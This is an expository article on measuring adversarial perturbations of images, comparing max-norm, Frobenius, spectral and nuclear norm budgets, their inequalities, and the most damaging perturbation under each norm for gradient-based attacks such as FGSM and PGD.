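# Measuring adversarial image perturbations: the max-norm convention compared with the spectral and Frobenius norms

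## Images, attack budgets and the norms that measure them

An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberate change to an image that makes a classifier mislabel it, although a person still sees the same thing in it. The classifier is usually a neural network, which takes pixel values and outputs a score for each possible label. The US standards institute NIST (2025) classifies such attacks as evasion in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, and calls the altered image an adversarial example. Researchers fooled the linear classifiers in spam filters with evasion attacks in 2004, and in 2013 two groups independently used gradient methods to fool neural networks.

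Whether a change counts as small depends on how it is measured. A norm assigns a vector or matrix a non-negative size such that doubling the object doubles its size, the size of a sum never exceeds the sum of the sizes, and only the all-zero object has size zero. Papers on attacks mostly use the max-norm, the largest change to any single pixel value. A perturbation can also be measured by its Euclidean length or, when its entries are arranged as a matrix, by the spectral and nuclear norms, which are computed from its singular values. Each norm allows a different set of perturbations and so yields a different attack.

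### The attack problem

Write X for the original image, Y for its correct label and f for the classifier. A loss function ℓ turns the classifier's output and the correct label into one number, which is large when the classifier is badly wrong. The attacker adds a perturbation E and tries to

maximise ℓ(f(X + E), Y) over all E with ‖E‖ ≤ ε and X + E a valid image.

The double bars stand for the size of E in some norm, and ε is the attacker's budget. The condition on X + E keeps every pixel value inside its range, which is 0 to 1 or 0 to 255 depending on the software. *Low-Rank Adversarial PGD Attack* (Savostianova, Zangrando and Tudisco, 2024) states the problem for an arbitrary norm, as here, and notes that a best perturbation always exists because the allowed set is closed and bounded. It is hard to find because the loss of a neural network has many local peaks. Lecture notes from MIT call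 the choice of allowed set domain-specific. Besides norms, they list another option, the set of images that trigger similar activity inside a second network.

Two standard attacks need the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. The gradient has one number for each pixel value, which is the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. Computing the gradient directly requires full knowledge of the network, which NIST calls the white-box setting.

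*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The method uses only the sign of each gradient entry and moves every pixel value by ε in that direction, so E = ε · sign(gradient). It needs only one gradient computation. With ε = 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, it raised the error rate of a simple classifier of handwritten digits to 99.9%.

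In the version of projected gradient descent (PGD) described in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), the attacker repeatedly takes a short step along the sign of the gradient and projects the result back into the allowed set if it has left it. For a max-norm budget, projecting means trimming every pixel change to lie between −ε and ε. For a Euclidean budget, it means shrinking the whole perturbation until its length is ε.

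Adversarial training, the most widely used defence, uses the same maximisation to attack the training images and then adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss on the attacked versions.

The usual score for a classifier under attack is its robust accuracy. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind a public leaderboard of defended classifiers, defines this as the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly for every perturbation in the allowed set. Nobody can try every perturbation, and for the usual norm budgets the exact calculation is NP-hard even for a single-layer network. Researchers therefore run attacks and measure the share of images that the classifier still labels correctly. A stronger attack might cause it to mislabel some of those images, so the measured share is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

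In an early version of the leaderboard, the top entry for CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 colour pictures in ten classes, labelled 92.23% of unaltered images correctly. The benchmark's standard battery of four attacks reduced that to 66.58%, and one more attack reduced it to 66.56%. A robust accuracy is hard to interpret without its norm and budget. These figures are for a max-norm budget of 8/255, or eight of the 255 steps between black and full brightness, while the leaderboard's Euclidean budget for the same pictures is 0.5.

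How loose the bound is depends on how close PGD and related attacks come to the true maximum. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five test images and found that the runs ended at local maxima with very similar values. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. The result is good evidence about what gradient methods can find, but it does not rule out an isolated higher maximum.

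### Two ways to store an image

A colour image with M rows, N columns and K channels (three, for red, green and blue) holds M × N × K numbers, which most attack papers treat as one long vector. For a CIFAR-10 image, this vector has 3,072 entries. Neither its largest entry nor its Euclidean length depends on which pixels were neighbours in the image.

Kumar (2018), in *A general metric for identifying adversarial images*, instead keeps each channel as an M by N matrix and places the channels along the diagonal of a larger matrix, with zeros everywhere else:

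```
      | red     0      0   |
X  =  |  0    green    0   |
      |  0      0    blue  |
```

A CIFAR-10 image becomes a 96 by 96 block matrix X, with one block for each color channel. The attacked image is X + E, where E has the same layout and holds the changes to each channel. The vector and block matrix forms of an image contain the same information, since each can be converted into the other, but the matrix has singular values.

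### Singular values and rank

Take one channel of a tiny image, two pixels by two, and let the perturbation be

```
E  =  | 3  1 |
      | 1  3 |
```

in brightness steps out of 255. As a matrix, E turns vectors into other vectors. It sends (1, 1) to (4, 4), which is four times as long, and (1, −1) to (2, −2), which is twice as long. For every other direction the stretching factor lies between 2 and 4. The two extreme factors, 4 and 2, are the singular values of E. In general a matrix maps the vectors of length one onto an ellipse, or its counterpart in more dimensions, and the singular values are the half-lengths of the axes. To compute them, one multiplies Eᵀ (E with its rows and columns exchanged) by E and takes the square roots of the eigenvalues of the product, an eigenvalue being the factor by which a matrix scales a vector whose line it leaves alone. Here the eigenvalues are 16 and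 4.

Stretching vectors is not something one normally does with a picture, and another reading is more useful. The singular value decomposition writes a matrix as a sum of simple patterns, each the product of one column profile and one row profile, with the singular values as weights:

```
E  =  4 · | ½  ½ |  +  2 · |  ½  −½ |
          | ½  ½ |         | −½   ½ |
```

The pattern with weight 4 brightens all four pixels evenly, and the one with weight 2 is a checkerboard. The rank of a matrix is the number of its non-zero singular values, so E has rank 2, and a low-rank perturbation is a weighted sum of a few such patterns. In *A Singular Value Perspective on Model Robustness*, Jere, Kumar and Koushanfar (2020) truncate this sum for whole photographs by keeping the k largest singular values of each channel and setting the rest to zero. No matrix of rank k is closer to the original channel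 in the spectral norm, and the result often looks like a blurred copy. Singular values of exactly zero are rare in real perturbations, so Savostianova and colleagues describe attacks as approximately low-rank.

### Four sizes for one perturbation

The max-norm of E is its largest absolute entry, 3. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, √(9 + 1 + 1 + 9) = √20, or about 4.47. The spectral norm is the largest singular value, 4, and the nuclear norm is the sum of the singular values, 4 + 2 = 6.

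Flattening E row by row gives the vector (3, 1, 1, 3). Its Euclidean length is again √20, because the formula squares and adds the same four numbers. The Frobenius norm is thus what attack papers call L2. It can also be computed from the singular values. The sum of the squared entries of E equals the sum of the diagonal entries of EᵀE, which equals the sum of that matrix's eigenvalues, and those eigenvalues are the squared singular values of E. In the example, they are 16 and 4, which add up to 20.

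The spectral and nuclear norms do depend on the layout. The table compares E with two variants, one with a 3 and a 1 swapped and one with the sign of a single entry changed.

| Rows of the perturbation | Max-norm | Frobenius | Spectral | Nuclear | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) and (1, 3) | 3 | 4.47 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| (3, 3) and (1, 1) | 3 | 4.47 | 4.47 | 4.47 | 1 |
| (3, 1) and (1, −3) | 3 | 4.47 | 3.16 | 6.32 | 2 |

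When the rows are (3, 3) and (1, 1), one is a multiple of the other, so the perturbation has only one nonzero singular value, which equals its Frobenius norm. The sign change instead gives two equal singular values. Swapping whole rows or columns of the perturbation, or rotating it by 90 degrees, does not change its singular values. The norms also bound one another, which limits how much they can differ.

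The singular values of a colour image in block form are those of all its channels pooled. Kumar counts min(M, N) of them, which is right for a grey image, but an image with three channels has three times as many, so a CIFAR-10 image has 96 rather than 32. The spectral norm is the largest singular value in any channel, and the nuclear norm is the sum of the channels' nuclear norms. Savostianova and colleagues average over the channels instead, so their nuclear norm for a colour image is a third of the block matrix's. In block form, a pattern that is identical in red, green and blue also counts three times towards the rank, whereas it would count once if the three channels were placed side by side in one wide matrix.

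Kumar writes ‖X‖₂ for the spectral norm, but Savostianova and colleagues use the same symbol for the Frobenius norm. The nuclear norm is also called the trace norm or the Schatten 1-norm. *Trace-Norm Adversarial Examples* (2020) proposes it as an attack budget. Schatten norms apply an ordinary vector norm to the list of a matrix's singular values. The sum of the list is the nuclear norm, its Euclidean length is the Frobenius norm, and its largest entry is the spectral norm.

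### Four confusions of name

In matrix theory, the "infinity norm" of a matrix usually means the norm induced by the vector infinity norm, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can increase the largest absolute entry of a vector. *Convex Optimization without Projection Steps* (2011) gives its value in a footnote as the largest row sum of absolute entries. For the matrix E above, that is 3 + 1 = 4, while the max-norm is 3. The two are easy to confuse in code. In an example from the documentation of NumPy, Python's standard numerical library, the same infinity-norm command is applied to the whole numbers from −4 to 4 and returns 4 when they are arranged as a vector but 9 when they are arranged as a 3 by 3 matrix. Anyone who uses that command to check a max-norm budget on an unflattened channel gets the wrong number. NumPy's default norm returns 7.746 for both layouts, because the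 Frobenius norm of a matrix equals the Euclidean length of the vector of its entries.

"Max-norm" has a second meaning in statistical work on filling in the missing entries of a matrix. Cai and Zhou (2013), in *Matrix Completion via Max-Norm Constrained Optimization*, define it as the smallest value, over all factorisations M = UVᵀ, of the length of the longest row of U times the length of the longest row of V. They write ‖M‖max for this norm and ‖M‖∞ for the largest absolute entry, which Kumar writes as ‖·‖max. The matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) has a largest absolute entry of 1 but a factorisation norm of √2, or about 1.41. This follows from two bounds that Cai and Zhou list. The factorisation norm is at least the nuclear norm divided by the square root of the number of entries, 2√2 / 2, and at most the largest absolute entry times the square root of the rank, 1 × √2, and both bounds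 equal √2. An FGSM perturbation is a matrix of such signs multiplied by ε, so its factorisation norm can exceed ε.

"Spectral" often refers to frequencies. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) is about frequency bands, and so is *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019), which reports that adversarial training shifts perturbations towards lower frequencies. Fourier analysis writes every image as a sum of the same fixed waves, with low frequencies for gradual changes of brightness and high ones for fine detail, whereas the patterns in a singular value decomposition depend on the matrix. A checkerboard of +ε and −ε across a whole channel has the highest frequency that a pixel grid can hold, but its rank is one, the same as that of a uniform brightening. Savostianova and colleagues mix the two meanings when they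 describe an image's singular values as its frequencies.

Papers on defences often discuss the spectral norm of a network's weights, which is different from the spectral norm of the perturbation. A layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, and the spectral norm of W is the largest factor by which this can lengthen a vector. For the first layer, the vector is the flattened perturbation, whose length is the Frobenius norm of E. If W has spectral norm 2 and E has Frobenius norm 0.5, the layer's output before any further processing moves by at most 1, whatever the individual singular values of E are. A small spectral norm in the weights therefore corresponds to a Euclidean budget for the attack, not a spectral one. Low rank can also describe either the perturbation or the weights. *Trace-Norm Adversarial Examples* contrasts its low-rank perturbations with an earlier defence that pushes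 a network's filters, the small arrays of weights that slide across the image, towards low rank.

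## The inequalities between the norms

For any perturbation matrix E, the four norms always come in the same order:

max-norm ≤ spectral norm ≤ Frobenius norm ≤ nuclear norm.

The rank of E and the number of pixels limit how much the norms can differ. For a single M by N channel, s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … are the singular values, r is the rank, and P is the smaller of M and N, which is the highest possible rank.

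### From the largest entry to the nuclear norm

The spectral norm s₁ is the largest factor by which E can lengthen a vector. The vector with a 1 in position j and zeros elsewhere has length one, and E maps it to column j of E, so no column is longer than s₁. A column's length is at least the absolute value of each of its entries, so max-norm ≤ spectral norm. Eᵀ has the same singular values as E, so the same argument applied to Eᵀ shows that no row of E is longer than s₁ either.

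The max norm equals the spectral norm, s₁, only when some entry has absolute value s₁. No row or column can have Euclidean length greater than s₁, so every other entry in that entry's row and column must be zero. The rest of the matrix must have a spectral norm of at most s₁. A single changed pixel meets these conditions, as does a diagonal line that changes one pixel in every row and column of a square channel by the same amount.

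The next two steps use only the singular values. The squared Frobenius norm is s₁² + s₂² + …, which is at least s₁², so the spectral norm cannot exceed the Frobenius norm. For the nuclear norm, expand the square of the sum:

(s₁ + s₂ + …)² = (s₁² + s₂² + …) + 2(s₁s₂ + s₁s₃ + s₂s₃ + …).

The left side is the squared nuclear norm, and the first bracket on the right is the squared Frobenius norm. The products in the second bracket are never negative. Both steps are equalities exactly when at most one singular value is non-zero, so the spectral, Frobenius and nuclear norms of a rank-one perturbation are equal.

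Nikiforov (2015) proves a more general version for the Schatten norms in *Beyond graph energy*. The Schatten p-norm is the p-th root of the sum of the p-th powers of the singular values. It is the nuclear norm when p = 1, the Frobenius norm when p = 2, and the spectral norm in the limit as p goes to infinity. The norm never increases as p increases, and it stays the same only if the second-largest singular value, s₂, is 0.

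### Bounds in the other direction

A matrix of rank r has r non-zero singular values, none larger than s₁. Its squared Frobenius norm is therefore at most r·s₁², and so

Frobenius ≤ √r × spectral.

The two sides are equal when all the non-zero singular values are equal.

The corresponding bound on the nuclear norm comes from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the dot product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths. Take the vectors (s₁, …, s_r) and (1, …, 1). Their dot product is the nuclear norm, and their lengths are the Frobenius norm and √r. Hence

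nuclear ≤ √r × Frobenius,

again with equality when the non-zero singular values are all equal. *Guaranteed Minimum Rank Approximation from Linear Observations by Nuclear Norm Minimization* (2009) proves it this way, and Recht, Xu and Hassibi (2008), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Success of the Nuclear Norm Heuristic*, combine it with the previous bound to get nuclear ≤ r × spectral.

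The 2 by 2 perturbation with rows (3, 1) and (1, −3) reaches both bounds. Its two singular values are equal, so its Frobenius norm is √2 times its spectral norm, and its nuclear norm is √2 times its Frobenius norm. We can tell that the singular values are equal without computing them, because the two rows have the same length and are perpendicular. Nikiforov shows that a matrix with no more rows than columns reaches the bounds at full rank exactly when its rows have these two properties.

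The remaining bounds involve the number of pixels. The squared Frobenius norm is a sum of MN squared entries, each at most the square of the max-norm, so

spectral ≤ Frobenius ≤ √(MN) × max-norm.

The Frobenius norm reaches the bound when every entry has the same absolute value, whatever the signs. An FGSM perturbation meets this condition unless some gradient entry is exactly zero or a pixel is clipped to its valid range. The spectral norm reaches the bound only if the matrix also has rank one. A rank-one matrix of signs is a column of signs multiplied by a row of signs. Examples include the uniform shift, stripes and the checkerboard.

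Combining the bounds gives nuclear ≤ √P × √(MN) × max-norm. Equality requires all entries to have the same absolute value and all singular values to be equal. For a channel with no more rows than columns, Nikiforov identifies the matrices that reach equality as multiples of partial Hadamard matrices. When the entries are real, a partial Hadamard matrix has entries of +1 and −1 and mutually perpendicular rows.

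One more inequality explains why the spectral and nuclear norms often rank perturbations in opposite orders. Since no singular value exceeds s₁, the sum s₁² + s₂² + … is at most s₁ × (s₁ + s₂ + …), or

Frobenius² ≤ spectral × nuclear.

An attack with a fixed Frobenius norm can have a small spectral norm only if its nuclear norm is large.

### Four perturbations with the same largest change

The table compares four perturbations of one 32 by 32 channel, the size of a CIFAR-10 channel, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The largest change allowed to any pixel is ε = 8/255, or 0.0314, and all four perturbations reach exactly this limit.

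| Perturbation | Rank | Max-norm | Spectral | Frobenius | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel changed | 1 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| Uniform shift | 1 | 0.031 | 1.004 | 1.004 | 1.004 |
| Random signs | 32, almost surely | 0.031 | about 0.35 | 1.004 | about 4.8 |
| Hadamard signs | 32 | 0.031 | 0.177 | 1.004 | 5.68 |

The perturbations in the first two rows have rank one, so each has a single non-zero singular value, which equals its Frobenius norm. This value is ε for the single pixel and √1024 × ε = 32ε = 1.004 for the uniform shift.

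In the third row, a fair coin decides the sign of each of the 1,024 changes. Squaring removes the signs, so the Frobenius norm is still 1.004, but the singular values now depend on the coin tosses. *Introduction to the non-asymptotic analysis of random matrices* (Vershynin, 2010) gives a theorem by Bai and Yin for N by n matrices whose entries are independent and identically distributed, with mean zero, variance one and a finite fourth moment. As N and n grow and their ratio approaches a constant, the largest singular value is √N + √n, with an error that is small compared with √n. Coin-toss signs satisfy the conditions. For N = n = 32, the formula gives 2√32 = 11.3, and multiplying by ε gives an estimate of 0.355 for the spectral norm.

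This is a limit for large matrices, and 32 by 32 is not very large. Vershynin also shows that, for normally distributed entries, the average largest singular value is at most √N + √n at every matrix size. Random signs behave much like normal entries here, so the largest singular value of a typical 32 by 32 pattern is probably slightly below 0.355.

The nuclear norm requires the average singular value rather than the largest. Bordenave and Chafaï (2011), in *Around the circular law*, state the quarter circular law. If one divides the singular values of a large n by n random matrix by √n, their histogram approaches the curve √(4 − x²)/π between 0 and 2. The mean of that distribution is

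(1/π) ∫₀² x√(4 − x²) dx = 8/(3π) ≈ 0.849,

which also follows from the formula for odd moments in *Applications of Large Random Matrices in Communications Engineering* (2013). The 32 singular values of the perturbation thus average about 0.849 × √32 × ε = 0.151, and they add up to 4.82. Convergence of the histogram does not in general imply convergence of the mean, because a few enormous values could escape notice in the histogram and still shift the average. With random signs this cannot happen, since the mean of the squared values after division by √n is exactly one.

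Nikiforov's survey provides a check on the constant. For a typical large network of n points, the 0/1 matrix that records the links has a nuclear norm of about 4/(3π) × n^1.5, half the value for random signs. The value is halved because each entry differs from the average of ½ by only ½, while a random sign differs from its average of 0 by 1. The average itself adds a rank-one pattern, whose contribution to the nuclear norm is negligible at that scale.

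The last row uses a Hadamard matrix, a square matrix of +1 and −1 in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. One of size 32 is easy to build. Start with the single entry 1 and repeatedly replace the matrix H by

```
| H    H |
| H   −H |
```

Each replacement doubles the size of the matrix and multiplies every singular value by √2. After five replacements, the matrix has 32 singular values, all equal to √32. After scaling by ε, each is 0.177 and their sum is 5.68.

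Among 32 by 32 matrices of signs, Hadamard matrices have the smallest spectral norm. The squared singular values of any sign matrix of this size add up to 1,024, so they average 32, and the largest singular value is at least √32. It equals √32 only if all the singular values do, which makes the matrix a Hadamard matrix. Hadamard matrices also have the largest nuclear norm. A matrix of random signs has about 85% of the maximum nuclear norm and about twice the minimum spectral norm.

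Every sign pattern with this budget thus has a Frobenius norm of 1.004, a spectral norm between 0.177 and 1.004, and a nuclear norm between 1.004 and 5.68. This includes any FGSM perturbation with no zero gradient entries and no clipped pixels. The signs in an actual attack come from a gradient and aren't random, so the random row doesn't predict measured values, but it does provide a reference point for judging them.

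PGD can leave some pixels with changes smaller than ε, and the Bai–Yin theorem does not cover entries of unequal size. *An Introduction to Matrix Concentration Inequalities* (2015) covers any fixed matrix whose entries have their signs flipped at random. The expected spectral norm is at most a constant times the Euclidean length of the longest row or column, times the fourth root of the logarithm of the smaller dimension. That last factor is 1.36 for a 32 by 32 channel. The spectral norm can never be less than the length of the longest row or column, so random signs keep its expected value within a modest factor of that lower bound even when the changes are uneven.

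### Colour images

For the block matrix of an image with K channels, Kumar prints these inequalities, with P = min(M, N):

spectral ≤ Frobenius ≤ √P × spectral

max-norm ≤ spectral ≤ √(MK × NK) × max-norm

The lower bounds are correct, but both factors on the right need changing for colour images. Neither correction appears in Kumar's paper. Both corrections follow from counting the singular values and the entries of the block matrix.

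The factor √P is too small. Consider a colour image with a single pixel, and change its red, green and blue values by 1 each. The block matrix of the perturbation is the 3 by 3 identity matrix, whose spectral norm is 1 and whose Frobenius norm is √3. Here P = 1, so the printed inequality would require √3 ≤ 1. The block matrix has KP singular values, not P, so the correct bound is

Frobenius ≤ √(KP) × spectral.

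For a CIFAR-10 image, the factor is √96 = 9.80 instead of √32 = 5.66. A perturbation with a Hadamard pattern in all three channels attains the corrected bound, with a spectral norm of 0.177 and a Frobenius norm of 1.74. For grey images, such as the handwritten digits in Kumar's experiments, K is 1 and the printed version holds. The error also does not affect Weyl's and Mirsky's classical bounds on how much a perturbation can change an image's singular values, which Kumar cites next, because neither contains the factor √P.

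The factor on the max-norm has the opposite fault. It simplifies to K√(MN), and the inequality is true but K times looser than it has to be. It would suit a matrix in which all MK × NK positions could be non-zero. A CIFAR-10 block matrix has 9,216 positions, of which only the 3,072 inside the three blocks can hold a change. The spectral norm of the whole is the largest spectral norm of any one channel, so the single-channel bound still applies:

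spectral ≤ √(MN) × max-norm.

At a max-norm of 8/255, this bound limits the spectral norm to 1.004, while the printed factor gives 3.01. Shifting one channel uniformly by that max-norm reaches the 1.004 limit, and shifting the other two channels as well does not raise the spectral norm.

The Frobenius and nuclear norms do grow with the number of channels, because they add contributions from every channel. Repeating one pattern in all three channels multiplies its Frobenius norm by √3 and its nuclear norm by 3. These factors are specific to the block layout. If one instead places the three channels side by side in a 32 by 96 matrix, a uniform shift of all of them has rank one and a spectral norm of 1.74. A spectral budget for colour images is therefore incomplete unless the layout is specified.

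### Converting one budget into another

Because the norms are ordered, the sets of perturbations they allow at the same budget ε are nested. Any perturbation with nuclear norm at most ε has Frobenius norm at most ε, any with Frobenius norm at most ε has spectral norm at most ε, and any with spectral norm at most ε has max-norm at most ε. The max-norm therefore allows the largest set. An attacker has far more freedom under a max-norm budget of 0.1 than under a Frobenius budget of 0.1, so comparing the two at equal ε reveals little about the norms themselves.

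A conversion asks for the smallest budget in a second norm that still contains everything the first budget allows. For the Euclidean length of a flattened image with d entries, *What Is a Vector Norm?* (2021) gives the two-sided bound

max-norm ≤ Euclidean length ≤ √d × max-norm.

A CIFAR-10 image has d = 3,072, so a max-norm budget of 8/255 allows a perturbation with a Euclidean length of up to 55.4 × 0.0314 = 1.74. A 224 by 224 colour image, a common input size for larger networks, has d = 150,528, so the same budget allows a length of up to 388 × 0.0314 = 12.17. The spectral and nuclear limits follow from the bounds for colour images in block form.

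| Largest value that a max-norm budget of 8/255 allows | 32 by 32, colour | 224 by 224, colour |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral norm | 1.00 | 7.03 |
| Frobenius norm | 1.74 | 12.17 |
| Nuclear norm | 17.0 | 316 |

An attacker can reach the Frobenius limit from any starting image, because every pixel value can move eight steps in at least one direction. Reaching the other two limits requires particular sign patterns, and a very dark or very bright pixel may not be able to move far enough in the required direction. For many photographs, the true maximums for these two are therefore somewhat lower than the table's figures.

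A max-norm budget must be as large as a Euclidean budget to contain every perturbation the Euclidean budget allows. The RobustBench leaderboard's Euclidean budget of 0.5, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, changes each value by 0.5/55.4 = 0.009, or 2.3 of the 255 brightness steps. Concentrated on a single value, the same budget allows a change of 0.5, half the full range. The max-norm budget must therefore be at least 0.5, about sixteen times 8/255.

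Neither of the leaderboard's two CIFAR-10 perturbation sets contains the other. A proof that a classifier withstands every perturbation of Euclidean length up to 0.5 would leave most of the 8/255 max-norm set uncovered, since covering all of it requires a length of 1.74. A proof for the 8/255 max-norm set covers only Euclidean lengths up to 0.031, because a longer perturbation could change a single pixel value by more than 8/255.

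Spectral budgets convert in the same way. On a CIFAR-10 image in block form, a spectral budget of δ limits every pixel change to δ and the Euclidean length of the perturbation to 9.80δ. To include everything that the 8/255 max-norm budget allows, δ must be 1.004. But a spectral budget that large also allows a single pixel value to change from black to full brightness, which the max-norm budget is meant to exclude.

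### What it means for norms to be equivalent

Textbooks often state that all norms on a finite-dimensional space are equivalent. The word has a precise meaning here. Two norms are equivalent if there are positive constants c and C such that, for every E,

c × (first norm of E) ≤ second norm of E ≤ C × (first norm of E).

Such constants exist because all E whose first norm is 1 form a closed and bounded set, on which the second norm is continuous and never zero. The second norm therefore has a smallest value c > 0 and a largest value C on this set, and scaling extends the two bounds to every other E. *What Is a Matrix Norm?* (2021) states the result for matrices and tabulates the best possible constants for several common norms, with a matrix attaining each constant.

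The theorem implies that if a sequence of perturbations of one image shrinks to zero in the max-norm, it also shrinks to zero in the other three norms. Similarly, a set of perturbations that is closed and bounded in one norm is closed and bounded in all of them, so whether a best attack exists does not depend on the norm.

The equivalence of norms does not prevent a perturbation from being small relative to one attack budget and large relative to another. UT Austin's *Subsection 1.2.6 Equivalence of vector norms*, a course text, presents the theorem as ruling out vectors that are small in one norm and large in another. On a CIFAR-10 image, however, a uniform shift of 8/255 is within the max-norm budget, but its Euclidean length is three and a half times the leaderboard's Euclidean budget. A change of 0.4 to a single pixel value is within the Euclidean budget but almost thirteen times the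 max-norm budget. Both examples satisfy the equivalence inequalities, whose constants for this pair of norms are 1 and 55.4.

The constants also depend on the size of the image. Between the max-norm and the Euclidean length, C is 55 for a CIFAR-10 image, 388 for a 224 by 224 colour image and 6,000 for a colour photograph of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels. Changing that photograph by eight brightness steps everywhere gives a Euclidean length of 188. No single constant works for all sizes, because if every pixel of an n by n channel changes by 1/n, the Frobenius norm is 1 for every n, while the max-norm falls towards zero as n grows.

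Rescaling does not reduce how much two norms can disagree, which is measured by the ratio of the upper constant to the lower one. Dividing the Euclidean length by √d gives the root-mean-square change per pixel value, which never exceeds the max-norm. The upper constant is then 1 at every image size, but the lower constant falls to 1/√d, because a change to a single pixel value has little effect on the root-mean-square of a large image. The ratio therefore remains √d.

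The spectral and Frobenius norms of a perturbation can differ more on larger images, even when every pixel changes by the same magnitude. On an n by n channel, a uniform shift of ε and a pattern of random signs of size ε both have a max-norm of ε and a Frobenius norm of nε. The spectral norm is nε for the uniform shift and about 2√n × ε for the random signs, so the shift's is about 2.8 times as large on a 32 by 32 channel and 7.5 times as large on a 224 by 224 channel.

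## The most damaging perturbation under each norm

For a small enough perturbation, the loss changes almost in proportion to it. Let G be the gradient of the loss, arranged as a matrix in the same layout as E. Then

ℓ(f(X + E), Y) ≈ ℓ(f(X), Y) + ⟨G, E⟩,

where the inner product ⟨G, E⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries, G₁₁E₁₁ + G₁₂E₁₂ + … . The first term on the right does not depend on E, so the attacker only has to make the inner product as large as the budget allows. The original attack problem is hard, but this one has an exact solution for each of the four norms, at least while the limits on pixel values are ignored.

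### Dual norms

Every norm has a dual norm, which is the largest inner product that G can have with a perturbation of size at most 1:

dual norm of G = max ⟨G, E⟩ over all E with ‖E‖ ≤ 1.

Multiplying E by ε multiplies the inner product by ε, so the attacker can raise the linearised loss by at most ε times the dual norm of G. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) points out that the dual norm appears only because the attacker fits E to the gradient. The pixels' contributions then add up, whereas under random noise they would mostly cancel.

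The dual norm also gives an estimate of the budget an attack needs. In *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms*, Balda, Behboodi and Mathar (2018) replace the loss with the correct label's lead, which is its score minus the highest score of any other label. The smallest budget that can change the linearised classifier's label is this lead divided by the dual norm of the lead's gradient.

### Four budgets and their solutions

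Under a max-norm budget, each pixel value can change independently by up to ε. The product of a pixel's change and its entry in the gradient G is largest when the change has size ε and the same sign as the entry. The best perturbation is therefore ε·sign(G), and the gain is ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries. This is the FGSM perturbation, so FGSM solves the linearised problem exactly.

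For a Frobenius budget ε, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the inner product of G and E by the product of their Frobenius norms, with equality when E is a positive multiple of G. The most damaging perturbation is therefore ε·G/‖G‖_F, and the gain is ε‖G‖_F.

Balda and colleagues derive one formula that covers both the max-norm and the Frobenius norm. The Lp norm is the p-th root of the sum of the p-th powers of the absolute changes. Under an Lp budget, the size of each pixel value's change should be proportional to the absolute gradient raised to the power q − 1, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. For the max-norm, p is infinite and q is 1, so the power is 0 and all changes have the same size. For the Frobenius norm, p is 2 and the power is 1, so the changes are proportional to the absolute gradient. As p falls towards 1, the power grows without limit and the change becomes concentrated on the pixel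 value with the largest absolute gradient.

A spectral budget calls for the singular value decomposition of the gradient, G = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, in which each uᵢ is a column profile and each vᵢ a row profile of length one. Substituting it into the inner product gives

⟨G, E⟩ = s₁ · u₁ᵀEv₁ + s₂ · u₂ᵀEv₂ + … .

A perturbation with spectral norm at most ε cannot stretch any vᵢ to a length above ε, so each factor uᵢᵀEvᵢ is at most ε and the whole sum is at most ε(s₁ + s₂ + …). The perturbation ε(u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …) reaches this limit. If the profiles uᵢ and vᵢ are the columns of matrices U and V, this perturbation is ε·UVᵀ, and its gain is ε times the nuclear norm of G. *When Muon Meets Task Interference* (2026) gives the proof in this form. The solution keeps every pattern in the gradient but weights them all equally. As Bernstein and Newhouse note in *Old Optimizer, New Norm* (2024), it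 is unique only if G has full rank. Otherwise the attacker can add patterns perpendicular to those of G, with weights up to ε, without exceeding the budget or changing the gain.

For a nuclear-norm budget, we decompose E instead. Its singular values add up to at most ε, and a pattern with weight t contributes at most t·s₁ to the inner product, because G cannot stretch a vector by more than s₁. The total is therefore at most ε·s₁. The attacker reaches this bound by putting the whole budget into the gradient's strongest pattern, which gives the rank-one perturbation ε·u₁v₁ᵀ and a gain of ε times the spectral norm of G. *Generating Structured Adversarial Attacks Using Frank-Wolfe Method* (Kazemi, Kerdreux and Wang, 2021) builds an image attack from this solution, which takes little computation because it needs only the top pair of singular vectors.

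These last two solutions follow the same rule as the Lp ones, applied to singular values instead of pixels. Under a Schatten p-norm budget, the singular values of the most damaging perturbation are proportional to those of G, each raised to the power q − 1. *From SGD to Muon* (2026) proves this for the Schatten norms from Frobenius to spectral. The Frobenius norm belongs to both families, so its solution is the rescaled gradient.

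On a colour image in block form, a spectral budget lets the attacker use the full ε in every channel, because the spectral norm depends only on the largest singular value. Under a nuclear budget, by contrast, the most damaging perturbation changes only the channel whose gradient has the largest singular value.

### A two-by-two example

Suppose the gradient of a tiny grey image is

```
G  =  | 2  1 |  =  3 · | ½  ½ |  +  1 · |  ½  −½ |
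      | 1  2 |         | ½  ½ |         | −½   ½ |
```

Its singular values are 3 and 1. The absolute values of its entries add up to 6, the Frobenius norm is √10 ≈ 3.16, the nuclear norm is 4 and the spectral norm is 3. The table gives the best perturbation for each budget, with all values in units of ε.

| Norm of the budget | Rows of the best perturbation | Gain | Its Frobenius norm | Its max-norm |
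|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-norm | (1, 1) and (1, 1) | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Frobenius | (0.63, 0.32) and (0.32, 0.63) | 3.16 | 1 | 0.63 |
| Spectral | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 4 | 1.41 | 1 |
| Nuclear | (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 3 | 1 | 0.5 |

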